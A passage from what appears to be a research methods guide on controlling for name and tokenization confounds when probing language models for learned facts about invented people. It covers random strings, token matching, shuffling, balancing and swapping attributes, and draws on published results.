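The nurse-and-pilot experimenter could do the same with her 200 names. Suppose her probe scores 80% both before and after the model trains on the biographies. The second score would not be evidence that the model learned anyone's job. If the score rose to 95% instead, the model probably learned something, though the 15-point gain could understate how much.

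A score of 50% on the original model is good evidence against a surface prior, but not proof. The activations may encode a name's ending in a form that a linear probe can't use, and fine-tuning may make the ending easier to read. The experimenter should also try several layers and token positions, because the signal may be present in only some of them.

Training order is an easier case for this check than gender or nationality, because nobody would expect a name to suggest which of six stages a model learned it in. The model in this experiment learned the gender and nationality of many of the 16,000 people, but the published probes tested only training order. Probing for gender before and after fine-tuning would show whether random strings also work for an attribute that names normally suggest.

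### Meaningful aliases assigned at random

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse", made by randomly combining words from lists of 2,000 adjectives and 2,000 nouns. They also varied the wording of the training examples much more. The probe distinguished the first group from the last with about 80% accuracy.

These aliases carry a lot of meaning, and a model could easily expect a prickly cyan mouse to be small, blue and bad-tempered. But the words had nothing to do with a person's place in the training order, so their meaning couldn't help the probe. An experimenter can therefore get a trustworthy result with meaningful names, as long as their meaning is unrelated to the attribute she is testing.

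Accuracy was lower than the 90% for random strings, perhaps because the familiar words made it harder for the model to keep the aliases apart, or because the more varied training examples weakened the signal. Using the varied examples with strings like "sjdhf" would distinguish between these explanations.

### Falekefud Rabajevu

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how well commercial fine-tuning services teach models new facts. One of their datasets describes 25 fictional people, including Falekefud Rabajevu, a 32-year-old farmer who weighs 126 pounds and lives in Wokoxiber. They call each name "a randomly generated string", but Falekefud Rabajevu has a capitalised first name and surname and is easy to pronounce, unlike a string such as "sjdhf".

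The printed examples, including Labigih Surubadew and Zihipel, all alternate consonants and vowels. If every letter were equally likely in every position, a nine-letter and an eight-letter name would both follow this pattern only about once in 3.7 million tries. The program evidently chose random letters within this pattern, which makes the results sound like names. Falekefud is therefore a pronounceable invention like Arobynn, and a model may well associate the name with a gender or origin.

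Alternating consonants and vowels can bring back a gender cue. A string that starts with a consonant ends in a vowel if it has an even number of letters and in a consonant if it has an odd number. Faqapi is therefore more like Pelcra, which also ends in a vowel, and Falekefud is more like Pelcrad, which also ends in "d". With 21 consonants and 5 vowels, only 19% of fully random strings would end in a vowel.

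None of this biases the answers in FineTuneBench, because Wu and colleagues drew each person's attributes at random. It could bias them if someone reused the names and chose attributes that seemed to suit them. "Random" can describe the letters, the syllables or the assignment of attributes, so researchers should specify which they mean.

Their results also show why it helps to question a model before fine-tuning. The models answered yes-or-no questions such as whether Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 61% right before it was told anything about these people and 59% right after training on their descriptions. Without the first score, the second might look like weak evidence of learning. After fine-tuning, the model could repeat only 5% of the facts it had trained on.

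### Replacing "wug" with "kifosa"

Conclusions about a model may depend on which made-up words the researcher picked. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested this on 22 language models in *COMPS*. Their main task uses two versions of a short text. One reads "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." and the other replaces "robin" with "penguin". The model is correct if it assigns "can fly" a higher probability in the robin version.

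Misra and colleagues used four nonce words from research on children's language: "wug", "dax", "blicket" and "fep". These words may be new to a child, but they probably appear in a model's training text. A model may also associate "wug" with birds, because drawings usually show a wug as a bird. They therefore generated four replacements by alternating random consonants and vowels: "ruhisin", "kifosa", "rosibif" and "lepuvu".

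The table gives the percentage of items on which a model made the same choice after a change to the text, averaged over the 22 models. For the last column, the original nonce words were kept and "is a" was changed to "is a type of".

| Task | New nonce words | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| One nonce word | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Two nonce words, irrelevant one first | 73.9 | 88.5 |
| Two nonce words, irrelevant one second | 73.0 | 88.0 |
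| Overall | 80.0 | 90.0 |

Misra and colleagues conclude that their choice of nonce words caused no noteworthy bias. This seems right for the tasks with one nonce word. When a text introduces two, as in "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin", the model has to decide which of them can fly. In these tasks, replacing the nonce words changed about 27% of the model's choices, more than twice as many as changing the wording did. The other 73% or so stayed the same, which is not especially high, since a model that picked at random would make the same choice half the time.

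The difference probably comes from how the tasks compare words. When a task uses one nonce word, "wug" appears in both versions, so anything it suggests about birds largely cancels out. When a task uses two, the model compares "a wug can fly" with "a dax can fly", and an existing association with either word can decide the answer. Misra and colleagues used every ordered pair of their four words equally often, which helps keep such associations from affecting the overall accuracy, though they can still affect individual answers.

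Average accuracy stayed broadly similar with the new words. Most models still struggled when the irrelevant word came second, though two of the GPT-Neo models improved to around chance. The choice of strings is therefore less of a concern for a researcher who reports an average over many items than for one who draws conclusions from a few. Random letters don't guarantee a neutral word, since "rosibif" is one letter away from "rosbif", the French for roast beef.

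### Familiar words in tests of generalisation

Replacing words made a much larger difference in tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Such a test might train a model on sentences where "hedgehog" is always the subject, then test it on sentences where "hedgehog" is the object. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, point out that this test doesn't work for pretrained models, because the large body of general text they have already learned from very likely contains "hedgehog" as an object many times.

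To fix this, they replaced the critical words in COGS, a benchmark where a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In one version, they used character strings that did not occur in the pretraining data. In another, they gave each word a single new vector, so that it had no spelling. T5, a pretrained model, did worse in both versions than with the original words.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, extended the experiment to GeoQuery, a set of questions about geography, and SCAN, where a model turns commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. They tried strings of fully random letters and strings that alternated consonants and vowels. Scores dropped sharply for the two pretrained models, T5 and BART, but not for models trained from scratch.

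The replacement also changed how the models ranked. Sun and colleagues compared the rankings of six models using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1. Between the original and altered tests, τ ranged from 0.54 to 0.69 for GeoQuery, and was about 0.60 for COGS and below 0.30 for SCAN. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, since repeating the same test with different random seeds gave an average τ of only 0.76.

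Kim and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that the earlier ones were inflated. T5 seemed to generalise from a few training sentences, but it could rely on what it had learned about the words in pretraining. The models trained from scratch had no earlier exposure to the words, which would explain why their scores did not fall when the words changed.

The other possibility is that new strings are hard for a pretrained model to process. The tokenizer breaks them into fragments that rarely occur together, and the model has to learn each string as well as the task. Results from models trained from scratch can't rule this out, because every word is new to those models at the start, and a random string may be no harder for them than "hedgehog". The version with a single new vector avoids the fragments, but an untrained vector may cause other difficulties.

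Both explanations are probably partly right. To separate them, a researcher could first train the model to use the new strings in simple sentences that don't give away the answers, until it handles them as well as ordinary words. If its score on the generalisation test stayed low, prior exposure would be the better explanation. If the score recovered, much of the original drop must have come from the strings.

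Random strings also leave the rest of the sentence familiar. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) found that Llama 2 beat a model trained from scratch at translating new sentence structures, but cautions that Llama 2 may have seen those structures in pretraining. A sentence structure that is certain to be new to a model is much harder to find than a new word is to invent.

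A probe's score can be ambiguous in the same way. If it falls from 80% with names to 55% with random strings, the names may have hinted at the jobs, or the model may have failed to learn biographies of people called "sjdhf". The experimenter should ask the model directly about the jobs in both conditions before deciding which explanation is right.

### Do results on strings apply to names?

A model may store facts about random strings differently from facts about people or places, even if it learns them well. Reliable results from an experiment on strings like "sjdhf" would then be misleading about names.

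*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports this objection. The researchers taught models which countries various invented places were in and measured how many facts the models forgot. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", which end in eight random hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f). For two intermediate types, the researchers replaced one or two tokens of a name like Bergadena with pieces of an identifier.

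Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish real cities from things that are not places, then applied it to the invented places. For each type, the table gives the probe's average estimate of the probability that it is a city, and the drop in the model's accuracy on known facts, in percentage points, after it learned 10,000 new ones.

| Type of place | Estimated probability of a city | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
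|---|---|---|
| Real city | 0.91 | |
| Recombined name | 0.71 | 10.3 |
| One token replaced | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Hexadecimal identifier | 0.29 | 2.1 |

The 0.71 score comes from a surface prior. The identifiers scored far lower even though "Loc" is a common abbreviation for "location". The probe gave this order only in the last few layers, and one of two smaller repeat runs found no clear order. A simpler measure gave the same order at almost every layer. It measures how closely the activations for each type point in the same direction as those for real cities.

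The gap in forgetting became very large with a million new facts, when the model lost 39 points with recombined names and no more than about 4 with identifiers. It had learned all the new facts in both cases, so a failure to learn the identifiers can't explain the difference. This also shows that a model can learn facts about unfamiliar strings with enough training. Someone who had tested only identifiers would have concluded that learning a million facts causes almost no forgetting.

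Kaplan and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the network has learned that Bergadena is in Greece. To a first approximation, the score it gives to an answer y for another place, such as Milan, changes by

δ = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, u_a is the vector for the new fact's answer (Greece), u_y is the vector for y, and ū is the average answer vector under the network's current prediction. The vectors k_new and k_old represent Bergadena and Milan, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is larger when two vectors are more alike. Bergadena's vector is close to Milan's, so learning the new fact also raises the score for Greece when the question is about Milan. An identifier's vector is less similar to Milan's, so learning the same fact about an identifier raises that score less.

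The explanation fits another of their results. With a million facts, recombined place names caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting, while identifiers caused about 4. This was true whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

Forgetting depends directly on how much new names resemble old ones, so random strings and names were bound to differ in that experiment. For training order, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same straight-line pattern with random strings and with phrases like "prickly cyan mouse", but such phrases are not much like people's names either. Neither experiment compares random strings with the names of invented people when a probe is used to detect a job or gender.

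An experimenter can make that comparison by training one copy of the model on biographies of Mirena and Tolvera and another on the same biographies with random strings in place of the names. If the probe works about equally well on both copies, its result doesn't depend on the names. If it works only on the copy trained with the names, even though both copies recall the jobs equally well, she should suspect a surface prior and check by probing the original model.

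## Matching names by how they are split into tokens

An experimenter who wants to keep names like Mirena and Tolvera, instead of replacing them with random strings, can choose them so that the tokenizer splits the nurses' names and the pilots' names in the same way. The simplest version of this control gives both groups the same number of tokens per name. In real names, token count correlates with gender and ethnicity, so a probe that detects it can partly sort people into social groups.

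### Token count and social group

Tokenizers usually keep a common name whole and split a rare one, and some groups' names are much more common in training text than others'. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, measured both patterns. They labelled 3,757 American first names by the gender and racial group that most often bears them, counted the names in reconstructions of four models' training text, and ran them through the models' tokenizers. The table gives the results for Wikipedia, which both BERT and XLNet were trained on.

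| Names of | Median occurrences in Wikipedia | Single token in BERT (%) | Single token in XLNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3 | 53.1 |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1 | 39.2 |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9 | 33.7 |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8 | 26.2 |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8 | 30.8 |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1 | 16.2 |

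The groups rank in the same order in the BERT column as they do by frequency. Across individual names, the rank correlation between frequency and whether a name is a single token ranged from 0.630 for T5 to 0.835 for BERT. In a list with equal numbers of White men's and Black women's names, about 88% of the names that BERT keeps whole would be White men's.

The GPT-2 figure for Black women's names is probably a mistake. It lists 54.1% of them as single tokens, slightly more than for White men's names, but Wolfe and Caliskan write that White men's names have the highest single-token share in every model. Black women's names were also among the rarest in GPT-2's training text.

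A model might treat two names differently because of the groups they suggest or because of how the tokenizer splits them. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate these causes. They took up to 30 names for each combination of gender, racial or ethnic group (four groups), and length in BERT tokens (one, two or three), for a total of 686 names. They put the names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should make no difference to the answer. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer when it contained a particular word. For example, when the person was called Nichelle, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile of 736 numbers.

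To compare two groups, An and Rudinger averaged three random profiles from each and assigned every name to the closer average. These assignments would be right about half the time if the model treated the groups alike, but for most pairs of groups they were right nearly every time. The method perfectly separated single-token names of Black women from those of White women, so equal token counts had not made the groups alike. It also separated names from the same group that had different token counts. However, the profiles of single-token names of Asian men and Asian women were indistinguishable. RoBERTa and GPT-2 showed the same tendencies less strongly.

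An and Rudinger didn't match the names on frequency, so some of the apparent effect of token count may come from how often the names appeared in the model's training data.

### Current tokenizers

Newer tokenizers show the same pattern. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran 497,583 first names through 12 tokenizers. Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer. Among 7,469 fairly common names with a clear majority group, 49.8% of the men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7% of the women's. Across groups, the figure ranged from 64.8% for White men's names to 12.1% for Black women's. If there were equal numbers of men and women, guessing "man" for every name that at least one tokenizer keeps whole and "woman" for the rest would be right 62% of the time.

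Nayeem and Rafiei found that men's names had 3.36 times the odds of being a single token, even after adjusting for frequency, length and racial group. But they measured frequency by how many people have a name, while a tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often the name appears in text. Wolfe and Caliskan found that men's names generally appear more often, so frequency in text may account for much of the remaining gap.

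Nayeem and Rafiei also looked for effects of token count inside models. They made 200 pairs of names, and the two names in each pair came from the same group and had similar frequency and length. One was a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and the other was two or three. They gave the models a short description of an applicant or patient that ended "In one adjective, [name] seems". They then read the probabilities of adjectives from a middle layer and weighted each adjective by its strength.

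On 100 held-out pairs, the single-token names scored higher on promise for a fellowship, competence for a job, trustworthiness for a loan and need for medical concern. The differences were small, with the probability of the relevant adjectives rising by 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They came mostly from Qwen, and Ministral showed the opposite effect for loans. Nayeem and Rafiei couldn't match the names on training frequency, so the split itself may not be the cause. Either way, a probe trained on names with different token counts could pick up a difference like this.

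Invented names are rarely single tokens, but the number of tokens per name can still differ between groups. Women's names in English tend to be longer than men's, so female-sounding names invented for the nurses would probably have more tokens than male-sounding names invented for the pilots.

### Four things to match

The number of tokens is the easiest thing to match, because the experimenter can tokenize every name and discard those with the wrong count. Counting letters isn't enough. The aliases in the training-order study, such as "sjdhf", all have the same number of letters but may not have the same number of tokens.

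A researcher also has to match the position at which she reads the activations. The second token is the end of a two-token name but the middle of a three-token one. Reading the last token solves that problem, but the last token of a longer name comes later in the sentence, and a probe may detect the difference. Averaging over all the name's tokens, as Wolfe and Caliskan did for one of their measures, can also reveal the token count, since an average of three activations tends to vary less than a single activation. Giving every name the same number of tokens and the same preceding words avoids these differences.

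How common the tokens are also matters, because training adjusts the vector of a common token far more often than that of a rare one. Wolfe and Caliskan found a related effect for whole names when they put every name into the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit. The activations of rare names changed less from sentence to sentence, with rank correlations of −0.52 to −0.76 between a name's frequency and the similarity of its activations across sentences. A probe might therefore distinguish names made of rare tokens from names made of common ones. Most companies don't publish their training text, but the order of merges in byte-pair encoding gives a rough ranking of how common the tokens are.

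The remaining thing to match is which tokens the groups share. Suppose a tokenizer splits eight invented names like this:

| Nurses | Tokens | Pilots | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velira | Vel + ira | Velock | Vel + ock |
| Kesira | Kes + ira | Kesock | Kes + ock |
| Dorira | Dor + ira | Dorock | Dor + ock |
| Bamira | Bam + ira | Bamock | Bam + ock |

Every name has two tokens and six letters, and the groups share their first tokens. But a probe that learns that "ira" means nurse and "ock" means pilot will classify every name correctly, including names held out for testing. The last token carries the full 1 bit of information about the job, even though the token count carries none.

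### A procedure for matching

For 200 nurses and pilots, the experimenter could proceed as follows.

1. Generate several thousand candidate names with one program, before deciding who will be a nurse.
2. Tokenize each candidate in the exact sentence where she will read the activations, including the space before the name. If the biographies also use the name at the start of a line or after a quotation mark, check those splits as well.
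3. Keep the names with the chosen token count. Pair each nurse's name with a pilot's name that has the same last token and whose other tokens are about equally common.
4. Divide the names between the probe's training and test sets so that all names with the same last token are on the same side.
5. Train a classifier on the tokens alone and check that it predicts the jobs no better than chance.

Close matches on several features at once are rare, so step 3 needs a way to trade one feature off against another. Nayeem and Rafiei ranked their pairs by

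score = |Δ log count| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 d,

where Δ is the difference between the two names, the shares are the proportions of bearers in the name's main racial group and gender, and d is 1 if the first letters differ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores mean closer matches. Invented names have no bearers, so the experimenter could drop the shares and replace the count with the frequency of the name's rarest token.

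The split in step 4 matters because the matching will rarely be perfect. Suppose 7 of the 10 names ending in "ra" belong to nurses. If some of those names are in the training set and others are in the test set, the probe can learn the imbalance and use it to predict the test labels. If all ten are in the test set, the probe has no training labels for that ending. With 20 endings of ten names each, the experimenter could test on four endings at a time and rotate through all of them.

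She can't do this for every token. Velira shares "Vel" with Velock and "ira" with Kesira, and if all names with a token in common had to stay together, chains like this would soon join the whole list into one block. She should prioritise the last token, because researchers often read the activation there and because much of the gender information in English names is at the end. If there are enough endings, she should also keep those with the same final letter together, such as "ra" and "na", because a probe may be detecting the letter.

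### The token-only classifier

The classifier in step 5 receives a list of the tokens in each name and nothing from the language model. Naive Bayes, which Zhong and colleagues used to find easy facts, would be good enough. The experimenter should run it on both the probe's split, which divides the names by ending, and an ordinary random split. Only the random split can show whether the endings predict the jobs, because in the probe's split the classifier never sees the test endings during training.

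A score near 50% on a small test set is only weak evidence that the names don't leak the job. With 40 names, guessing will usually score between 35% and 65%, so a leak that raises accuracy by ten points could go unnoticed. Rotating the test set through all 200 names narrows that range to roughly 43% to 57%. A score well below 50% also suggests a problem. If the jobs are balanced overall but not within each name ending, a test set with extra nurses leaves extra pilots in the training set, and a classifier that leans towards "pilot" will do worse than guessing.

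This classifier can't detect when two different tokens share a letter, so it may miss a pattern that the probe can use. A stricter version would receive the model's own token vectors, taken before the first layer. If that version also scores at chance, the probe's success is much harder to attribute to the tokens.

### Control names for 200 objects

*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) used matching to test whether a model's activations after a description of an object resemble its activations for the object's name. It tested Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini on 200 ordinary nouns rather than invented names.

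He compared the activation after each description with the activation at the last token of the correct name and of ten control names, each preceded by a space. If the correct name were a common one-token word and the controls were rare three-token words, it might stand out for that reason alone. He therefore considered only names with the same number of tokens as the correct name, took the 30 closest to it in familiarity to the model, and drew the controls from these at random. When fewer than 30 names had the right count, he allowed one token more or less, and for one five-token name he had to widen the range further.

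The score for each object was 1 if the correct name was the closest of the 11, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. Guessing would therefore average

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/11) / 11 ≈ 0.27.

The three models averaged 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91 in their best layers. Token count and familiarity are unlikely to explain scores that high, because the controls were similar in both. Cárdenas Piepereit also required the result to beat the same comparison made with the token vectors alone, which is close to the stricter check described above, and all three models met this requirement.

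He used Patchscopes as a second measure, scoring only the first token of each name. A control that began with the same token as the correct name would get the same score, so matching token counts was not enough, and he replaced any such control. The Patchscopes results stayed close to chance.

The findings need independent replication because AI agents wrote the descriptions and the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and because all three models are small. The matching method is still a useful example and would also work for invented names.

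### Limits of a match

Names that match under one tokenizer may not match under another. An and Rudinger report that "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2, "N" and "ancy", though that may be how GPT-2 splits the name without a leading space. Nayeem and Rafiei found 23,095 names that were a single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers, but only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. An experimenter who tests several models has to repeat the matching for each tokenizer or keep only the names that match in all of them.

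Matching token counts also leaves differences in the gender or origin that the tokens suggest. For example, Black and White women's names could be separated perfectly even when every name was a single token. Matching the last token removes more of these differences, but the beginning of a name can still suggest an origin, and the token-only classifier may not detect it. Suppose 20 pilots have names that sound Polish, each because of a different token. A classifier trained with only one example of each token can't learn that they have this in common, but a language model's training data may have included all of them in Polish names. Probing the original model before it is given the biographies is a better test for these associations.

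### The cost in names

Strict matching leaves few real names to choose from. An and Rudinger wanted 30 names per group, but with GPT-2's tokenizer they found only 8 single-token names for Hispanic women and 9 for Hispanic men. Nayeem and Rafiei began with almost half a million names and kept 400. To get 25 pairs in each of eight groups, they had to accept names with 50 bearers instead of the 100 they required elsewhere, and names with 65% of bearers in one group instead of 70%.

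Cárdenas Piepereit had the same problem when he matched objects that a model failed to name with objects it named correctly. Limiting differences in word frequency would have left him with fewer than 30 pairs, so he dropped the limit and adjusted for frequency statistically. He then had to estimate six parameters from 30 pairs for one model and 34 for another, which makes the adjusted results fragile.

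Matching may exclude the names an experimenter needs, even though a program can invent as many as she wants. If she is studying gender, she might want men's and women's names that sound natural, and in English these have few endings in common. Requiring the same endings in both groups would leave her mostly with names like Jordan, or with men's names that end in "a". Using only a few endings also makes the names resemble each other, so the model may confuse one person with another. It is usually better to require equal token counts, accept approximate matches on frequency, and rely on the split by ending to deal with shared tokens.

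Researchers can also change the tokenizer's vocabulary instead of the names. In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) did this for rare pronouns such as "xir", which the tokenizer split into "x" and "ir" while keeping "her" and "his" whole. They gave each rare pronoun its own token and trained the models further on text containing these pronouns. The models then chose the right pronoun up to 58.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% after training with the ordinary splits.

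Giving every invented person a new token, much as Kim and colleagues did for words in COGS, would make all the names equal in length and leave no pieces for a probe to detect. But Mirena would then no longer resemble Marina or any other name. Starting the new token's vector at the average of the old pieces' vectors would restore some of the information about spelling.

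## Assigning attributes across names

An experimenter can also keep names like Mirena but assign jobs so that the names don't predict them, which is called cross-assignment. If half the people with such names are nurses and half are pilots, the model may still associate the names with nursing, but a probe that detects only this association will be right half the time. There are three ways to do cross-assignment.

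- **Shuffling:** the experimenter puts her list of jobs in random order and matches it to the list of names.
- **Balancing:** she sorts the names by surface type, such as their ending, and makes exactly half of each type nurses.
- **Swapping:** she trains two copies of the model on the same names, and everyone who is a nurse in the first copy is a pilot in the second.

### Shuffling

Shuffling is the easiest of the three, and it lets the experimenter use real attributes. Verbalizers that guess from names do badly on the shuffled version of PersonaQA. Karvonen and colleagues chose this version partly because its answers are ordinary words that appear in models' pretraining data.

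Choosing each fact at random has much the same effect. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, wrote pairs of incompatible facts about real and fictional entities, then drew one from each pair at random for training. Gotthard Dietrich, an invented Swiss referee, issued either 317 or 305 yellow cards and worked in either 14 or 15 countries. His name suggests that he speaks German, but it gives no clue to which number was drawn from either pair.

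A shuffle can still leave accidental links, though, and in a small set they can be sizeable. For n names, the correlation between a yes-or-no feature, such as ending in "a", and a job with two values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1).

With 40 names, this is 1/√39, or about 0.16. Suppose 20 of the 40 names end in "a" and 20 of the people are nurses. At a correlation of 0.16, the rule "a final a means nurse" is right for about 58% of the 40 people. In about one shuffle in nine, either this rule or its opposite is right for at least 65%.

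A probe can use any feature of a name, not just its ending. With ten unrelated features, each dividing the names in half, there is a 70% chance that at least one predicts the job that well. Larger sets of names are much safer, because the standard deviation falls to 0.07 with 200 names and to 0.008 with 16,000.

Dividing the 40 names differently between training and test sets doesn't solve the problem, because the imbalance is in the whole list and tends to appear in both parts. Reshuffling the jobs among the names would help, but it requires training the model again. A permutation test only requires retraining the probe. The experimenter keeps the activations, shuffles the job labels at random a thousand times, retrains the probe each time, and counts how often it does at least as well as it did with the real jobs. If the model had learned nothing, the real jobs would be one more random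 labelling, so the spread of the thousand scores already includes the effect of accidental links between names and jobs. With 40 names the spread will be wide, and only a high score will stand out. This reasoning doesn't hold if the experimenter chose jobs to suit the names.

### Balancing

Balancing assigns ten of the 20 names ending in "a" to nurses and ten to pilots, and splits the other 20 names the same way, so the ending has zero correlation with the job.

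Features she didn't balance can still correlate with the assigned attribute by chance. The standard deviation of that correlation is still about 0.16 for a feature unrelated to the ending, but it falls to about 0.10 for one that has a correlation of 0.8 with the ending, because balancing the ending partly balances that feature too. Balancing on "ends in a" may therefore remove much of a gender cue, but it does little about names that sound Polish.

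A researcher can't always balance every combination of name features. Three yes-or-no features divide 40 names into eight types with an average of five names each, and five names can't be split into equal halves. Ten features would give 1,024 types, far more than the number of names. Balancing each feature separately is easier, but it can miss combinations. For example, long names ending in "a" might mostly belong to nurses even if long names and names ending in "a" are each evenly divided.

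Before fine-tuning the model, the experimenter can use a probe trained on real nurses and pilots to score how strongly each invented name suggests a nurse. She can then rank the names by score, pair neighbours, and toss a coin to decide which name in each pair is the nurse. The two names in a pair will then suggest a nurse about equally strongly, whatever features produced their scores. This doesn't balance endings that suggest neither job, which her later probe could still learn from its labels, so she should also match the names in each pair by their last token.

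### Swapping

In a swap, one copy of the model is trained with Mirena as a nurse and the other with Mirena as a pilot. The name is spelled the same way in both, so its surface features can't explain a difference between the two copies, even if the experimenter never considered those features.

Let a positive probe score mean "nurse" and a negative one "pilot". If a name's score is the sum of a prior and a learned association, then

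score as nurse = prior + learned,

score as pilot = prior − learned.

The prior is half the sum of the two scores, and the learned part is half their difference (first minus second). If Mirena scores 0.9 as a nurse and −0.1 as a pilot, her prior is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 and the learned part is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. The table gives two more made-up results.

| Name | Score as nurse | Score as pilot | Prior | Learned |
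|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirena | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tolvera | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Dorock | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

In the copy where Tolvera is a nurse, the probe gets her job right, although the model has learned nothing about her. The probe can also miss what the model has learned. The model learned almost as much about Dorock as about Mirena, but Dorock scores 0 as a nurse because his name suggests a pilot.

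The test works only if the experimenter does not retrain the probe on the second copy of her list. On the original list of 200 people, a probe that uses only a name's ending scores 80%. The same probe scores 20% on the second copy, where the jobs are reversed, which shows that it relies on the ending. If she trained a new probe on the second copy, it would learn that "a" now means pilot and score 80% again.

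Li and colleagues ran a rough version of this comparison with their two Llama models, one trained on the original PersonaQA facts and one on the shuffled facts. The table gives the accuracy of each model's read-outs, scored against the shuffled answers.

| Verbalizer and target model | Country | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, trained on the shuffled facts | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
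| Patchscopes, trained on the original facts | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning, trained on the shuffled facts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning, trained on the original facts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Patchscopes did about as well with a model that had never seen the shuffled facts as with one trained on them. Its scores of 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board games are therefore very unlikely to come from anything the target model learned.

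### Do the two parts add?

The calculation assumes that the prior and the learned association add together, and that the learned association is equally large whether Mirena is a nurse or a pilot.

The experimenter should use the raw score, w · h + b, rather than the probability the probe computes from it. Probabilities can't go above 1, so differences between large scores shrink when the scores are converted. Suppose the learned part is 2 for each of two names, but the first name has no prior and the second has a prior of 2. The probe's probabilities for the first name are 0.88 as a nurse and 0.12 as a pilot. For the second, they are 0.98 and 0.50. Half the difference is 0.38 for the first name and 0.24 for the second, even though the learned part is the same.

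To test whether the parts add, she can train a third copy on the same biographies with the jobs removed. If the parts add, Mirena's score in this copy should be 0.4, halfway between the name's other two scores. The original model would be a less suitable comparison, because fine-tuning on any biographies may change every name's score.

Some evidence suggests that models can represent a name and an attribute separately, at least when both are in the prompt. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), researchers gave a model a text about two people, each with an attribute, and replaced the activations for a person or an attribute with those from another text. The model then answered as though only that part of the text had changed. This evidence concerns facts a model has just read, and a model may store facts learned in fine-tuning differently.

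When the facts are in the prompt, swapping attributes between names requires no training. The experimenter can write "Mirena is a nurse" in one prompt and "Mirena is a pilot" in another, and give both to the same model. This is a good trial run, but it can't show what a model learned from biographies.

The learned part may include a rule about name endings as well as facts about Mirena. If 80 of the 100 names ending in "a" belong to nurses, the model could learn from the biographies that people with such names tend to be nurses. In the second copy it would learn the opposite. Mirena's score would then change between the copies even if the model learned nothing about her in particular. Balancing the jobs within each name ending, in both copies, removes this pattern. To check, the experimenter can score a few dozen similar names that appear in no biography. Their scores should be about the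 same in both copies.

### Does one probe work in both copies?

If the two copies represent jobs in different directions, a probe trained on the first may fail on the second, and its scores can't be added or subtracted. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this for probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to two later versions of that model, a chat model and one fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

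The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' accuracy hardly changed. Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. The base models' AUCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931, and the transferred probes' AUCs differed from these by −0.011 to +0.027.

Tsatsos also calculated how much of the separation between two classes a probe should keep after a rotation through an angle θ. If the classes were equal, round clouds of points, the share would be cos θ, which is 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes actually kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their output. He recommends testing a probe on the new model instead of estimating its accuracy from the angle.

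The two copies in a swap should be more alike than these models, because they start from the same model and train on texts that differ only in the jobs. But Tsatsos studied a distinction that the base models already represented, and two copies that learn new facts about invented people might store those facts differently.

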